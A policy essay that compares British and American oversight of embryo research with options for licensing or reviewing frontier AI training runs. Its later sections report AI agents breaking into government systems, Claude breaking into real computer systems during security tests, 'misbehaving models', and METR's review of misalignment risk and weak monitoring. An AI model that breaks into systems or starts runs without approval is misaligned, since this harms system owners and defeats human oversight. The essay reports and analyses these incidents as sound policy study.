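Procurement rules would also have to deal with Rabb's distinction. An agency that buys access to a finished model is paying to use it, after the developer has already paid for the training. If the condition covered only public funding of training, the government could still become a major customer for models that nobody had reviewed. The rule would also need to bar agencies from buying those models. Bush's solution, a cut-off date, would work badly for AI, because agencies limited to models trained before a given day would soon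 be using obsolete ones.

Land and power give the government more influence over companies that are building data centres. In January 2025 President Biden issued an order offering federal sites for AI data centres, on terms that included security standards and evaluations of the models developed there. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 but kept the policy of offering federal land. A company that dislikes the terms can buy private land. Power is harder to replace, since a large data centre can wait years for a grid connection, but some developers have installed gas turbines on site. Conditions on new connections would also not cover training runs in data centres that already have power.

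Tax breaks involve larger sums. Federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it, instead of over about six years. For a profitable company that buys $100 billion of chips, this postpones nearly $17 billion of tax. Many states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. At a rate of 6 per cent, the exemption on $10 billion of equipment is worth $600 million, three times the maximum value of one of the defence contracts. Legislators could reserve these benefits for companies that accept review. A developer racing to finish a model first might still choose to pay the tax rather than accept review.

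Export permissions work differently, because shipping controlled chips without one is a crime. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. The department could also require approval before anyone uses the chips for a large training run. This would make it harder for developers to avoid a national law by moving abroad, at least while American chips remain the best available. But it would not cover companies that train their models inside the United States, because they need no export permission.

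Congress has also used patent law as leverage against private embryo research. Since 2004 it has barred the patent office from granting patents on human organisms, including embryos, which makes the research less profitable without forbidding it. AI developers would lose less from a similar rule, because they protect their models mainly by keeping the weights and training methods secret.

Under most of these conditions, a company can still refuse review if it gives up the public money. The prospect of losing that money may be enough to persuade a company to accept review if it already wants a good relationship with Washington. But it is a weak safeguard against the company most determined to go ahead, which is the one a reviewer would most need to stop.

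### Barring a regulator from licensing AI

So far, American politicians have used funding conditions in AI policy mainly to discourage regulation. In 2025, Senate Republicans proposed denying some federal broadband money to states that enforced their own AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. That December, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold part of an existing broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

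Courts require the conditions Congress attaches to state funding to be unambiguous, not coercive and reasonably related to the purpose of the spending, as The New Atlantis explains in discussing how Congress might press states to ban cloning. A state could reasonably question how broadband funding relates to the safety of frontier models. That objection would also apply if a later Congress used the funding to make states require review.

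Other proposals restrict the regulator directly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, ruled out state approval of training runs. A spending bill could do something similar in one line by forbidding any agency to spend money on licensing AI models. That line would resemble the FDA rider but have the opposite immediate effect. The rider stops trials by preventing the FDA from handling applications, because a clinical trial is illegal without an application in effect. Training runs are legal without permission, so developers could continue them if no agency could issue licenses.

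That would change on the day a permit law took effect. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill, and a later spending bill barred the new department from spending money on writing its rules, the pause on advanced AI development would continue indefinitely. A clause that the industry had supported as protection against licensing could then shut the industry down, and opponents of AI could renew the clause each year. Failing to appoint the department's leaders might have the same result, as it did with the Ethics Advisory Board.

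A permit law must therefore specify what happens if the reviewer does not answer. If silence counts as approval, as it normally does with the FDA after 30 days, Congress could let every run through by cutting the reviewer's staff. If silence counts as refusal, an ordinary budget dispute could halt the industry. The government shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, one day longer than the minimum delay Anthropic has imposed on its next model.

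Refusal is the safer default where a mistake could be catastrophic, but developers would accept it more readily if the reviewer could keep working during a government shutdown. The law could let the agency fund reviews from applicants' fees without a new vote each year. It could also name a second body to take over if the first had too few members to make decisions. A later Congress could still undo all of this with a rider, and the embryo riders suggest it could do so without a separate vote on the House floor.

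## Licensing by a national authority

British law requires embryo researchers to have a licence, even in private laboratories. A similar law for AI would cover companies that don't need public money, which is why several proposals for reviewing training runs would require a licence.

### Six years without a law

The Warnock committee recommended a licensing authority in 1984, but the government was slow to legislate. In March 1985, a month after MPs backed Enoch Powell's bill, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority. Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London, chaired it, and other lay people sat alongside the doctors and scientists. The authority wrote guidelines, invited every British centre working on IVF or embryos to apply for approval, visited the centres and published yearly reports.

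Scientists had reasons to cooperate. The council could refuse them grants, the college could damage a doctor's standing, and a scandal would have helped the MPs who wanted a ban. But the authority could not force anyone to comply. Because multiple births are dangerous, it advised doctors to transfer no more than three embryos at a time, or four in exceptional cases. Ian Craft, who ran a private IVF clinic in London, objected to the limit. The authority could withdraw its approval of his clinic but could not close it.

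The Voluntary Licensing Authority renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority in 1989, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) replaced it on 1 August 1991. By then, clinics and laboratories had spent six years filling in applications, receiving site visits and following a written code. The HFEA kept these methods, which were now backed by criminal law.

The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire would start from a weaker position than the British authority, because each company will choose and pay its own auditor. A public funder and a professional body founded the British authority.

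### What an applicant has to show

Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to the HFEA in September 2015 for permission to edit the genes of human embryos, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *HFEA decides in favour of genetic editing application*. She planned to use CRISPR-Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to disable particular genes and see whether embryos could develop without them. The minutes and inspection report in the HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016) show how the authority handled her application.

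Applicants normally talk to the HFEA before they apply. Imperial College London's guide for its researchers, *HFEA License Applications* (2024), tells them to discuss the project with the compliance team first. Under its *General Direction 0008* (2024), the HFEA will not normally consider an application until the applicant has completed the form and paid the fee. Niakan's project had held a licence for stem cell work since 2005, so she formally applied for a renewal with additions. The committee still had to be satisfied on everything it would have checked for a new project.

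The research must serve a purpose that Parliament has approved. The 1990 Act, as amended, lists eight, including treating infertility, understanding miscarriage and developing treatments for serious disease. The committee accepted that Niakan's project served three of them. The test is generous, because the work need only appear "necessary or desirable" for a listed purpose. The committee was also content that benefits might come in the long term.

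The list of purposes has mattered more for other projects. The original Act named five, all concerned with reproduction or inherited conditions, and regulations added the study and treatment of serious disease in 2001. That change allowed the HFEA to grant Britain's first licence to create human embryos by nuclear transfer, which went to a team in Newcastle in August 2004. The team, which included Alison Murdoch and Miodrag Stojkovic, hoped eventually to treat diabetes with stem cells matched to the patient. The licence ran for one year. In May 2005 the team reported that it had grown a cloned embryo to the blastocyst stage but had not obtained stem cells from it.

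The HFEA applies a stricter test to the use of embryos and must be satisfied that the research requires them. Niakan argued that some of the genes she wanted to study are active in human embryos but not in mouse embryos of the same age, and that stem cells cannot reproduce everything an embryo does. The committee agreed, and also considered how many embryos she would need. Over the previous three years the project had received 736 and thawed 367, of which only 118 were good enough to use.

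### From peer review to decision

Two outside experts reviewed the plan. One could not support it, doubting that Niakan would get enough normal embryos at the very early stage that gene editing requires. The other questioned whether the design kept the number of embryos to a minimum and whether the team had enough experience. Niakan answered both in writing and sent further clarifications as late as the day before the committee met. The HFEA's staff concluded that the shortage of embryos affected whether the experiment would succeed, not whether it was necessary or desirable, and the committee agreed. A licence therefore means that a project is lawful and justified, even if a reviewer expects it to fail.

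Two inspectors visited the laboratory on 20 October. They checked, among other things, that staff labelled each embryo individually, that nobody paid the donors, and that research staff had no part in the donors' treatment. The one major problem they found was that no research ethics committee had approved the gene editing.

The ethics committee at first told Niakan to wait for the HFEA's licence before applying for ethics approval, but the HFEA's own guidance was that ethics approval should come first. A health minister later confirmed that the law does not require ethics approval before a licence, in an answer reproduced in UKPOL's *Robert Flello* (2016). The ethics committee agreed to consider her application only after several discussions.

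Four members of the Licence Committee, including a bishop and a geneticist who served as chair, decided the case on 14 January 2016. Their legal adviser told them they could postpone the decision or approve the project with a condition. They renewed the licence for three years, the longest term the law allows for research, but barred the new work until the HFEA had seen evidence that an ethics committee had approved it. The HFEA announced the decision on 1 February, less than five months after Niakan applied.

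### After the licence

Niakan was also the project's "person responsible". Under the HFEA's *Revised standard licence conditions* (2022), a laboratory may begin only the licensable activities its licence lists. If the person responsible can no longer do the job, the licence holder must tell the HFEA immediately and apply to appoint a substitute. Laboratories report on their research every year, and the committee asked to see Niakan's reports itself and to decide any further applications from her project.

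In 2017 her team reported in *Nature* that embryos without a working copy of the gene *OCT4* usually failed to form a proper blastocyst.

An applicant facing refusal can argue the case before the decision becomes final, then ask an appeals committee to consider it afresh, and then appeal to the High Court on a point of law. Working without a licence or giving false information to obtain one carries up to two years in prison. The maximum rises to ten years for acts that no licence can authorise, such as keeping an embryo beyond the fourteen-day limit.

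### A small regulator with few powers

At the end of 2025, 134 clinics and research centres held 142 licences, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 11 March 2026* (2026). In the year to March 2026, staff brought three new applications and 50 renewals to the licensing committees. The HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) gives an average of 60 working days from inspection to decision, up from 54 the year before but within the target of 80. That figure excludes the wait before the inspection. The authority has 88 staff and an operating income of £6.8 million.

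Very little of that money comes from scientists. The HFEA's latest published list, *Licence fees* (2024), sets the fee for a research application at £500, or £750 if the project involves deriving stem cells or nuclear transfer. Clinics pay £115 for each IVF cycle, so seven cycles bring in more than the most expensive research application. The HFEA once proposed raising the research fee from £200 to £6,000 to cover its costs. Nordling reported in *UK stem cell research 'at risk'* that scientists warned this would stifle their field.

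Clinics also get most of the attention. In its response to the HFEA's 2023 consultation on changing the law, PET (2023) complained that research seemed to be an afterthought and argued that researchers, like clinics, would benefit from more flexible inspections.

Inconsistent inspections can damage research. Lord Winston, an IVF pioneer, told the Lords in June 2026 that inspectors had one year called his research laboratory the best they had ever visited, and that a different group condemned it the next year although nothing had changed. He said his colleague Kate Hardy, a leading embryologist, was so upset that she gave up embryo research (Hansard, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). This is Winston's account of his own laboratory, and he blamed jealousy among inspectors who worked in private practice. Even so, a regulator that relies on the judgement of a few experts needs a way to keep that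 judgement consistent.

The HFEA itself complains mainly that it lacks intermediate powers. It can suspend or revoke a licence but cannot impose a fine, and closing a clinic hurts patients in the middle of treatment. *The regulation of scientific developments*, its 2022 discussion paper, also points out that the Act gives the HFEA no explicit options between "authorised for treatment" and "not authorised" when evidence about a new treatment is thin. In 2023 the HFEA asked ministers for the power to impose fines and a wider range of sanctions.

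The gap is narrower for research. The HFEA can postpone a decision, as its Licence Committee did in January 2026 when a research centre asked to change its activities. It can also grant a short licence, as it did for Newcastle, or hold back part of a project, as it did for Niakan. These tools work well before a scientist has permission, but they are less useful after a breach that deserves more than a warning and less than closure of the laboratory.

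The HFEA took no enforcement action in 2025, and nobody appealed against a licensing decision. The committee's chair, Graham James, saw this as evidence of high compliance. But a regulator whose main penalty is too severe to use could have the same record. The problem would be worse under an AI licensing law, because a government that relied on a company's models would hesitate to revoke its licence. The law should therefore include fines from the start, along with partial restrictions such as a temporary cap on the company's computation.

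### Three designs for AI

AI researchers have proposed licences since at least 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested that governments might require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially another to develop it. They argued for starting at the development stage because theft and internal use pose risks before release, and because some developers may never intend to release their models.

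To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Anderljung and colleagues compare this with American rules on experimental aircraft and on dangerous germs and toxins, which apply before anyone has a product to sell. They thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023 and should wait for evidence that AI could cause harm on a large scale. That condition is much closer to being met now that AI agents have broken into government systems and leading developers have delayed or held back models over safety concerns.

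*Certified Safe* (2024) borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. Any run above a large compute threshold would need a "Training Authorization" before it began. The application would describe the model, set a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would develop, and show that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. During the run, the regulator would monitor training and list the requirements for releasing the model, and the developer would design an experiment to meet each one. The developer would carry out the experiments after training.

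The third design phases in the requirement for permission. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, made public in July 2025) proposes first requiring developers to notify the government of planned frontier runs. As the risks grew, developers would also have to submit a safety case (a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe), and independent assessors could comment on it. Eventually the regulator would have to approve each run in advance. A company that refused to take part could lose access to the large quantities of advanced chips it needs for training.

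Belfield's sequence resembles what happened in Britain, where centres submitted their work voluntarily for six years before the law required it. This order would let officials learn to read training plans before they had to rule on them. But his first stage depended on reporting rules that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so an American regulator would have to start over, with far more capable models already in training.

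None of these designs has an obvious counterpart to the HFEA's list of purposes or its test of necessity. They would have the regulator judge whether a run is safe enough, and leave the developer to decide whether it is worth doing. That suits a technology with so many uses, since almost any developer could claim to be advancing medicine. But a reviewer could not refuse a risky run on the grounds that a smaller or more specialised model would do the same job. A legislature might want to let reviewers consider such alternatives for runs close to the limit of acceptable risk.

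### Few applicants, scarce experts

The number of applications should be manageable. Belfield expects regulation to cover five to ten companies, each starting one or two frontier runs a year. That makes five to 20 applications a year, fewer than the 53 new and renewed licences that the HFEA handled last year with a staff of 88.

Changes to approved runs would add to the regulator's work. The HFEA requires a laboratory to apply before it starts any activity its licence does not mention. An embryo project may go for years without needing to do this, but AI developers constantly adjust their data and methods. A regulator that had to approve every adjustment would soon fall behind, so a licence would have to permit a range of methods and require a new application only for a major change, such as a large increase in computation or a new ability to act without supervision.

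A licensing authority would find it harder to recruit experts than to recruit enough staff. In 2022 the HFEA warned that many regulators lacked the ability to understand the AI products entering fertility clinics, and those products were much simpler than a frontier model. Most people who can judge a plan for a frontier training run work for companies that are planning one, and a public body could not match their pay. Britain has an advantage because its AI Security Institute already employs people who test frontier models.

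Fees could fund the regulator. A fee of 0.1 per cent on a run costing $1 billion would raise $1 million, and 20 such runs would raise well over twice the HFEA's income. But charging for activity is risky. The HFEA went into deficit in 2025–26 partly because clinics carried out fewer IVF cycles than it had expected. An AI regulator that depended on a fee for each run would also lose income whenever it refused one, which would give it an incentive to approve runs. An annual levy on every large developer, whether or not it trained anything that year, would remove that incentive.

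### Speed and secrecy

The HFEA's average of 60 working days is twelve weeks, twice the minimum delay that Anthropic has imposed on its next model. At $2 an hour each, leaving 100,000 chips idle for that long would cost about $400 million. The true figure would be lower, because a company could use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. The company could also apply while still preparing the data and building the data centre, so the regulator could do most of its work before the chips were ready.

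Applicants would need to know the order in which reviewers would act. Niakan lost time because two bodies each expected the other to go first. An AI developer might need clearance from a licensing authority, a security agency and an energy regulator, and one of these bodies should manage the timetable.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle. The HFEA publishes its minutes and inspection reports, and the report on Niakan's project listed the genes she planned to disable and the order in which she would start on them. Embryologists can accept this because they intend to publish their results anyway. Competitors and foreign governments could use an equally detailed account of a frontier training run to copy it.

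The regulator would have to keep the technical file secret. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that the regulator collect only the information it clearly needs and share it with few people. It could still publish the decision, the main reasons and the conditions. Secrecy would make it harder for the public to check the review, so it would be more important that somebody independent, such as a committee of legislators with security clearance, can read the full file.

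Peer review would also need to change. An embryo researcher's plan can go to scientists at another university, but sending an AI company's plan to a competitor's employees would reveal the company's most valuable secrets. The regulator could instead use academics and former AI company employees as reviewers, and bar them from working for a competitor for some time afterwards.

### Who the reviewers answer to

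British law tries to stop embryologists from regulating themselves. The HFEA's chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and most members come from outside those professions. Nine of the 13 members at its March 2026 meeting were lay people. Two members declared paid or advisory work in the fertility sector, so the rule limits professional influence but does not eliminate it.

A lay majority would help an AI regulator too, but the companies would still have more influence than any embryologist. A university laboratory that loses its licence is one of many, whereas if an AI regulator had ten applicants, refusing one could change the market, and the company could afford to fight the decision in court and lobby to change the law. The regulator's staff would also get to know the same few companies well, and might hope to work for them later. With so few cases, it would be hard to tell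 from the approval rate whether the regulator had become too lenient.

Parliament would also have to decide how much to leave to the regulator. The HFEA complains that the 1990 Act is too prescriptive. The regulations on mitochondrial donation, for instance, permit only two named techniques, so the HFEA could not license a third even if it worked better. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a British regulator for the most advanced AI development that would work from flexible principles. This would let the regulator keep up with new training methods, but a powerful applicant could also more easily interpret vague principles in its own favour. Parliament could set the absolute limits and leave the technical standards to the regulator.

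### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Critics of licensing suspect, with some reason, that established companies want it because it would keep newcomers out. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, and *Certified Safe* counts the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the supporters of approval regulation.

Belfield replies that frontier training is already so expensive that no start-up, university or open-source group can afford it. A licence would add little to the cost, and smaller developers would stay below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for new entrants that need a licence.

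These replies address the cost of applying better than they address the power to refuse. If access to chips depended on a licence, as Belfield proposes, a newcomer that failed to get one could not compete. Regulators might also define safety by what existing companies do, and turn down a newcomer for working differently.

The HFEA's practice suggests a partial safeguard. The legal adviser to the committee that considered Niakan's application told it that earlier decisions were not binding, but that it would have to give fuller reasons for any decision that seemed inconsistent with them. An AI regulator with the same duty would have to explain, at least to a court, why it had demanded more from a newcomer than from Google. The threshold would also have to stay high enough to exempt ordinary companies, despite the case for setting it low.

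### Would they hold back useful work?

Delay can also harm patients. If a more capable model would speed up the search for a cancer drug, every month a regulator takes to approve the training run makes patients wait longer for treatment. Kate Hardy's departure shows that a licensing system can also drive away good researchers without refusing them a licence.

British embryologists have mostly accepted that bargain, because licensing also protects them. Niakan could edit human embryos openly, even though many people wanted to ban the work, because a public body had examined and approved her plan. AI developers may come to value similar protection as public distrust grows. It would matter less to a company that expected to fall behind a foreign competitor while waiting for approval.

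A regulator can approve part of a project so that caution does not delay all of it. The HFEA let Niakan's existing stem cell research continue while the gene editing waited for ethics approval. An AI regulator could likewise let a developer begin pretraining in a secure data centre but withhold permission to give the model internet access or use it in research until the developer had tested it.

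## Review by a specialised committee inside the institution

The United States never created an equivalent of the HFEA. In 2005 its leading scientific advisers instead proposed that each research institution review its own stem cell work through a specialised committee. Internal review may be the easiest form of prior review to apply to AI, because developers already have internal safety bodies and would not have to share their secrets with a government. Its weakness is that the institution under review chooses the reviewers.

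### Why ordinary ethics boards were not enough

American universities already had institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect people who take part in research. An IRB could check that a couple had freely agreed to donate an embryo. But a cell line is not a human subject, so once a researcher had derived cells from the embryo, the board generally had no further role unless the researcher could identify the donors. Federal funding conditions did not fill this gap because they did not apply to privately funded work.

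The National Academies, in *Guidelines for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2005), therefore proposed embryonic stem cell research oversight (ESCRO) committees. The Academies, private bodies that advise the government on science, thought the federal government was unlikely to set up a regulator soon. They followed the example of biologists in the 1970s, who voluntarily held off on some experiments combining DNA from different organisms until they had agreed on safety rules. The Academies hesitated to add another layer of bureaucracy but decided that such a sensitive field justified it. They wanted the committees to cover all human embryonic stem cell research, whoever paid for it.

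Each committee was to include experts in developmental biology, stem cell research, molecular biology, assisted reproduction, ethics and law, as well as members of the public. An institution could draw some members from its IRB, but the Academies did not want the committee to be a branch of the IRB, because the committee's duties went beyond protecting human subjects. It would also judge the scientific merit of projects, check where cell lines had come from, and keep a register of the institution's stem cell researchers and their work. A small institution could use a larger one's committee.

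### Allowed, reviewed or forbidden for now

The Academies sorted research into three classes. A scientist who wanted to grow nerve cells in a dish from an existing, anonymous cell line only had to notify the committee and show that the line had a proper origin and that the project had passed any other required reviews. The Academies expected the vast majority of experiments on existing lines to raise no serious ethical issue.

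Scientists needed the committee's approval to derive a new cell line. They had to explain why existing lines would not do, justify the number of embryos or eggs, and show that an IRB had approved how these were obtained. They also needed approval to put human stem cells into animals. The Academies suggested that reviewers ask whether animal cells would work instead, and whether the animal might acquire traits that people value as distinctly human. If the animal might come to look more human, reviewers should also ask whether the staff caring for it knew this.

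The last class was research that no committee should permit "at this time". It included growing an embryo beyond 14 days and putting human stem cells into the early embryo of a monkey or ape. These limits were easier to change than Britain's because they did not depend on a statute. The Academies wanted a national body to revisit the guidelines as the science changed but leave decisions on individual projects to local committees. They set up an advisory committee for this in 2006, and it had amended the guidelines three times by 2010.

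### How voluntary guidelines became binding

The Academies could not order anyone to follow their advice, so they asked others to enforce it. They wanted funders to consider compliance before awarding grants, journals to ask for proof of it before publishing results, and review committees to check it before renewing a project. A university could also make approval a condition of working in its laboratories.

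California went further than the guidelines and made committee review compulsory. The agency that distributes the state's $3 billion of stem cell money required committee approval for the projects it funded, and a 2006 law extended the requirement to human embryonic stem cell research with other funding. Douglas-Jones names Connecticut as the only other state that made such review compulsory (*Convene, represent, deliberate?*). Elsewhere, a company that used its own money and had no need to publish could ignore the guidelines.

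Most frontier AI developers are in that company's position. They fund their own work, would rather keep their best methods secret than publish them, and are little affected by pressure from universities. Of the forces that made the stem cell guidelines binding, only a law like California's, which applies regardless of who funds the work, would constrain them.

### How well the committees worked

In 2013 Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who had helped to write California's rules, proposed in the *American Journal of Bioethics* to "begin moving toward a world without ESCROs, at least as we have known them". He still described the committees as one of the great experiments in applied bioethics. Mary Devereaux and Michael Kalichman, of the University of California, San Diego, replied that the committees were "not dead yet".

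Greely had a good case when it came to routine work on existing lines, but later events favoured keeping the expertise. Since 2021 the international stem cell guidelines have relied on specialist reviewers to judge embryo culture beyond 14 days, and embryo models have given those reviewers more to do. An institution that had disbanded its committee would have had to build a new one just as the questions became harder.

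Douglas-Jones spent three months studying the system in 2013 and interviewed 18 members of stem cell and other ethics committees at three universities. She had hoped to watch meetings and read minutes but did not get access. One university on the east coast kept its members' names secret, and its administrator believed there had been death threats in the early years. A Midwestern university had begun publishing names and plain-language summaries of projects, but one of its members doubted that people outside the committee knew it existed. The third university had no ESCRO committee and relied on its older boards.

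A lawyer on the east-coast committee objected to its confidentiality rules. She thought the university had appointed non-scientists at least to appear to protect the public, but the rules would stop them from speaking out if they saw something alarming. Jonathan Moreno, who co-chaired the group that wrote the guidelines, had said that heightened oversight was essential to assure the public that the research was ethical. Few people had heard of the committees, so they could hardly provide that assurance.

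The interviews show how members understood their work, but not whether they made good decisions. The Academies asked each institution to keep its own register and did not propose a national one, so no national record shows how many projects the committees approved, refused or delayed. Approval alone is weak evidence that research is sound, since the South Korean cloning researcher Woo Suk Hwang had an ethics board's approval for work that turned out to be fraudulent.

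### Ethics boards at two biotechnology companies

Two companies had tried private review before the Academies acted. Geron, in California, helped pay for James Thomson's stem cell work. In July 1998, four months before Thomson published his results, Geron formed an ethics advisory board of five outside scholars under the ethicist Karen Lebacqz. The board required informed consent from donors, ruled out reproductive cloning, and called for an independent ethics board to approve all such research in addition to an IRB. But Geron picked the members itself and had been funding the research before the board existed.

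In November 2001, the Massachusetts company Advanced Cell Technology announced that it had cloned human embryos, the largest of which reached six cells. The company had an ethics board, chaired by Ronald Green of Dartmouth College. Glenn McGee, a bioethicist who had resigned from the board, called it a rubber stamp, and other critics dismissed it as window dressing for the company's marketing. Green and his colleagues replied in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2002 that the company's scientists and managers had listened to the board. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company could check it.

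Carl Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, warned in 2001 that ethicists on a company's payroll look like watchdogs but can serve as show dogs. A board member who is ignored can resign in public, and this sometimes works. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools, although a majority of its AI ethics board had recently voted against a much more limited trial. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the plan. But resigning in public is far less effective if the member has promised in writing not to explain why.

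### Committees for AI research

In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019) complained that people who called for AI review boards had not worked out how one would operate. She compared the boards that review research on people, on animals and on genetically engineered organisms. She chose the last kind, known as biosafety committees, as the best model because they have the most experience with projects whose results are uncertain.

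The strictness of biosafety review depends on the danger. A laboratory can buy genetically modified mice from a supplier without review, but it needs approval from both its local committee and the director of NIH to make a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors rely on. Jordan would likewise sort AI projects into four risk groups, beginning with harmless ones such as video games that adapt to the player. Local committees could send the riskiest projects to a federal committee. She also recommended a public register of projects, like those for clinical trials, and real power for AI experts on the committees. The committees would assess only the risk of harm, not whether AI research is worth doing.

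Her risk groups would be hard to apply to a frontier training run. A biosafety committee usually knows how infectious a virus is, and whether a vaccine exists, before anyone experiments on it. A committee reviewing a training run would have to assign a risk group to a model with unknown abilities. The Academies' three classes may adapt better, because they depend mostly on what the researcher plans to do. A developer could repeat an earlier run after giving notice, but would need approval for a much larger run or one that gives the model access to the internet. A run that an AI system started without human approval could belong to the forbidden class.

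Since 2020, Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has assessed AI projects before they receive grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI. Applicants describe how their project might harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from several fields comments and may ask for changes. The institute does not release the money until the process is complete.

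The organisers evaluated the first year, in which the panel considered 41 proposals and eventually supported them all. Every researcher who answered their survey was willing to use the process again, and 58 per cent thought it had influenced the design of their project. Because so few people answered, the true share could be anywhere from 37 to 77 per cent. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, misuse, and unrepresentative data.

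The Stanford figures suggest that reviewers can improve projects without refusing any, and that researchers do not necessarily resent them. They do not show whether the changes prevented harm. The projects were also small compared with a frontier run, and the researchers risked losing a grant rather than a lead over competitors. Still, Stanford's method of withholding something the researcher needs would work inside an AI company. Teams there compete for chips, so the company could refuse to schedule a large run in its data centres until the committee had approved it.

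### Who can stop a run inside an AI company

At OpenAI, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group assesses dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, oversees them. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. The committee also oversees development, but its strongest stated power, halting a release, applies to a model that already exists.

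At Google DeepMind, councils of senior staff review the company's plans when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. At Anthropic, an employee called the responsible scaling officer oversees the company's safety policy. A separate trust, whose members hold no shares in Anthropic, can choose most of its directors.

| Reviewer | Who appoints it | Power over a training run | Who checks it |
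|---|---|---|---|
| ESCRO committee | The research institution | Can refuse a stem cell project before it starts | Funders and journals; the state in California |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board | Oversees development; its strongest stated power is to halt a release | Two state attorneys general, under the 2025 agreement |
| Google DeepMind's safety councils | The company | Review plans; no published veto over a run | Mainly the company |
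| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | The company | Depends on the support of the chief executive and board | The board, and evaluators the company invites |

Developers sometimes slow or delay their own training. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning after a series of incidents with misbehaving models, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), and Anthropic later delayed its next pretraining run. In each case the company's leaders wanted to slow down, but a committee matters most when leaders don't want to.

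The closest thing to a test of such a committee's power came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had full legal authority to do so, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A safety committee that refused to approve a major training run might face the same pressure from employees and investors, even if its charter gave it the power to refuse.

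Companies can also rewrite the rules that their committees apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complaining that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A university committee that relaxed the Academies' limits would have departed from a standard that funders and journals could look up.

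### What METR could verify at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a chain of claims about why the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the assessment. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, then checked parts of it.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR Anthropic's case that its models would not cause catastrophic harm by pursuing their own aims. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

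METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The internal version let them judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, and compare that evidence with what the public had seen. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. But they could not find out what Anthropic had left out of both versions. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

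A company may leave something out because it does not know about it. Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing records for an outsider can evidently expose mistakes before the outsider has read them.

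METR has since gained better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company put the six evaluators in its offices and cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

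That exception proved to be large in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that redactions had affected the evidence, and list in general terms what it had and had not been able to discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to interpret even the full evidence.

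Access to the private version revealed one important difference. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but short of a doubling. Privately, it thought a factor above two was plausible, although its central estimate was slightly below two and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate on that measure, but "about two" would have been more informative.

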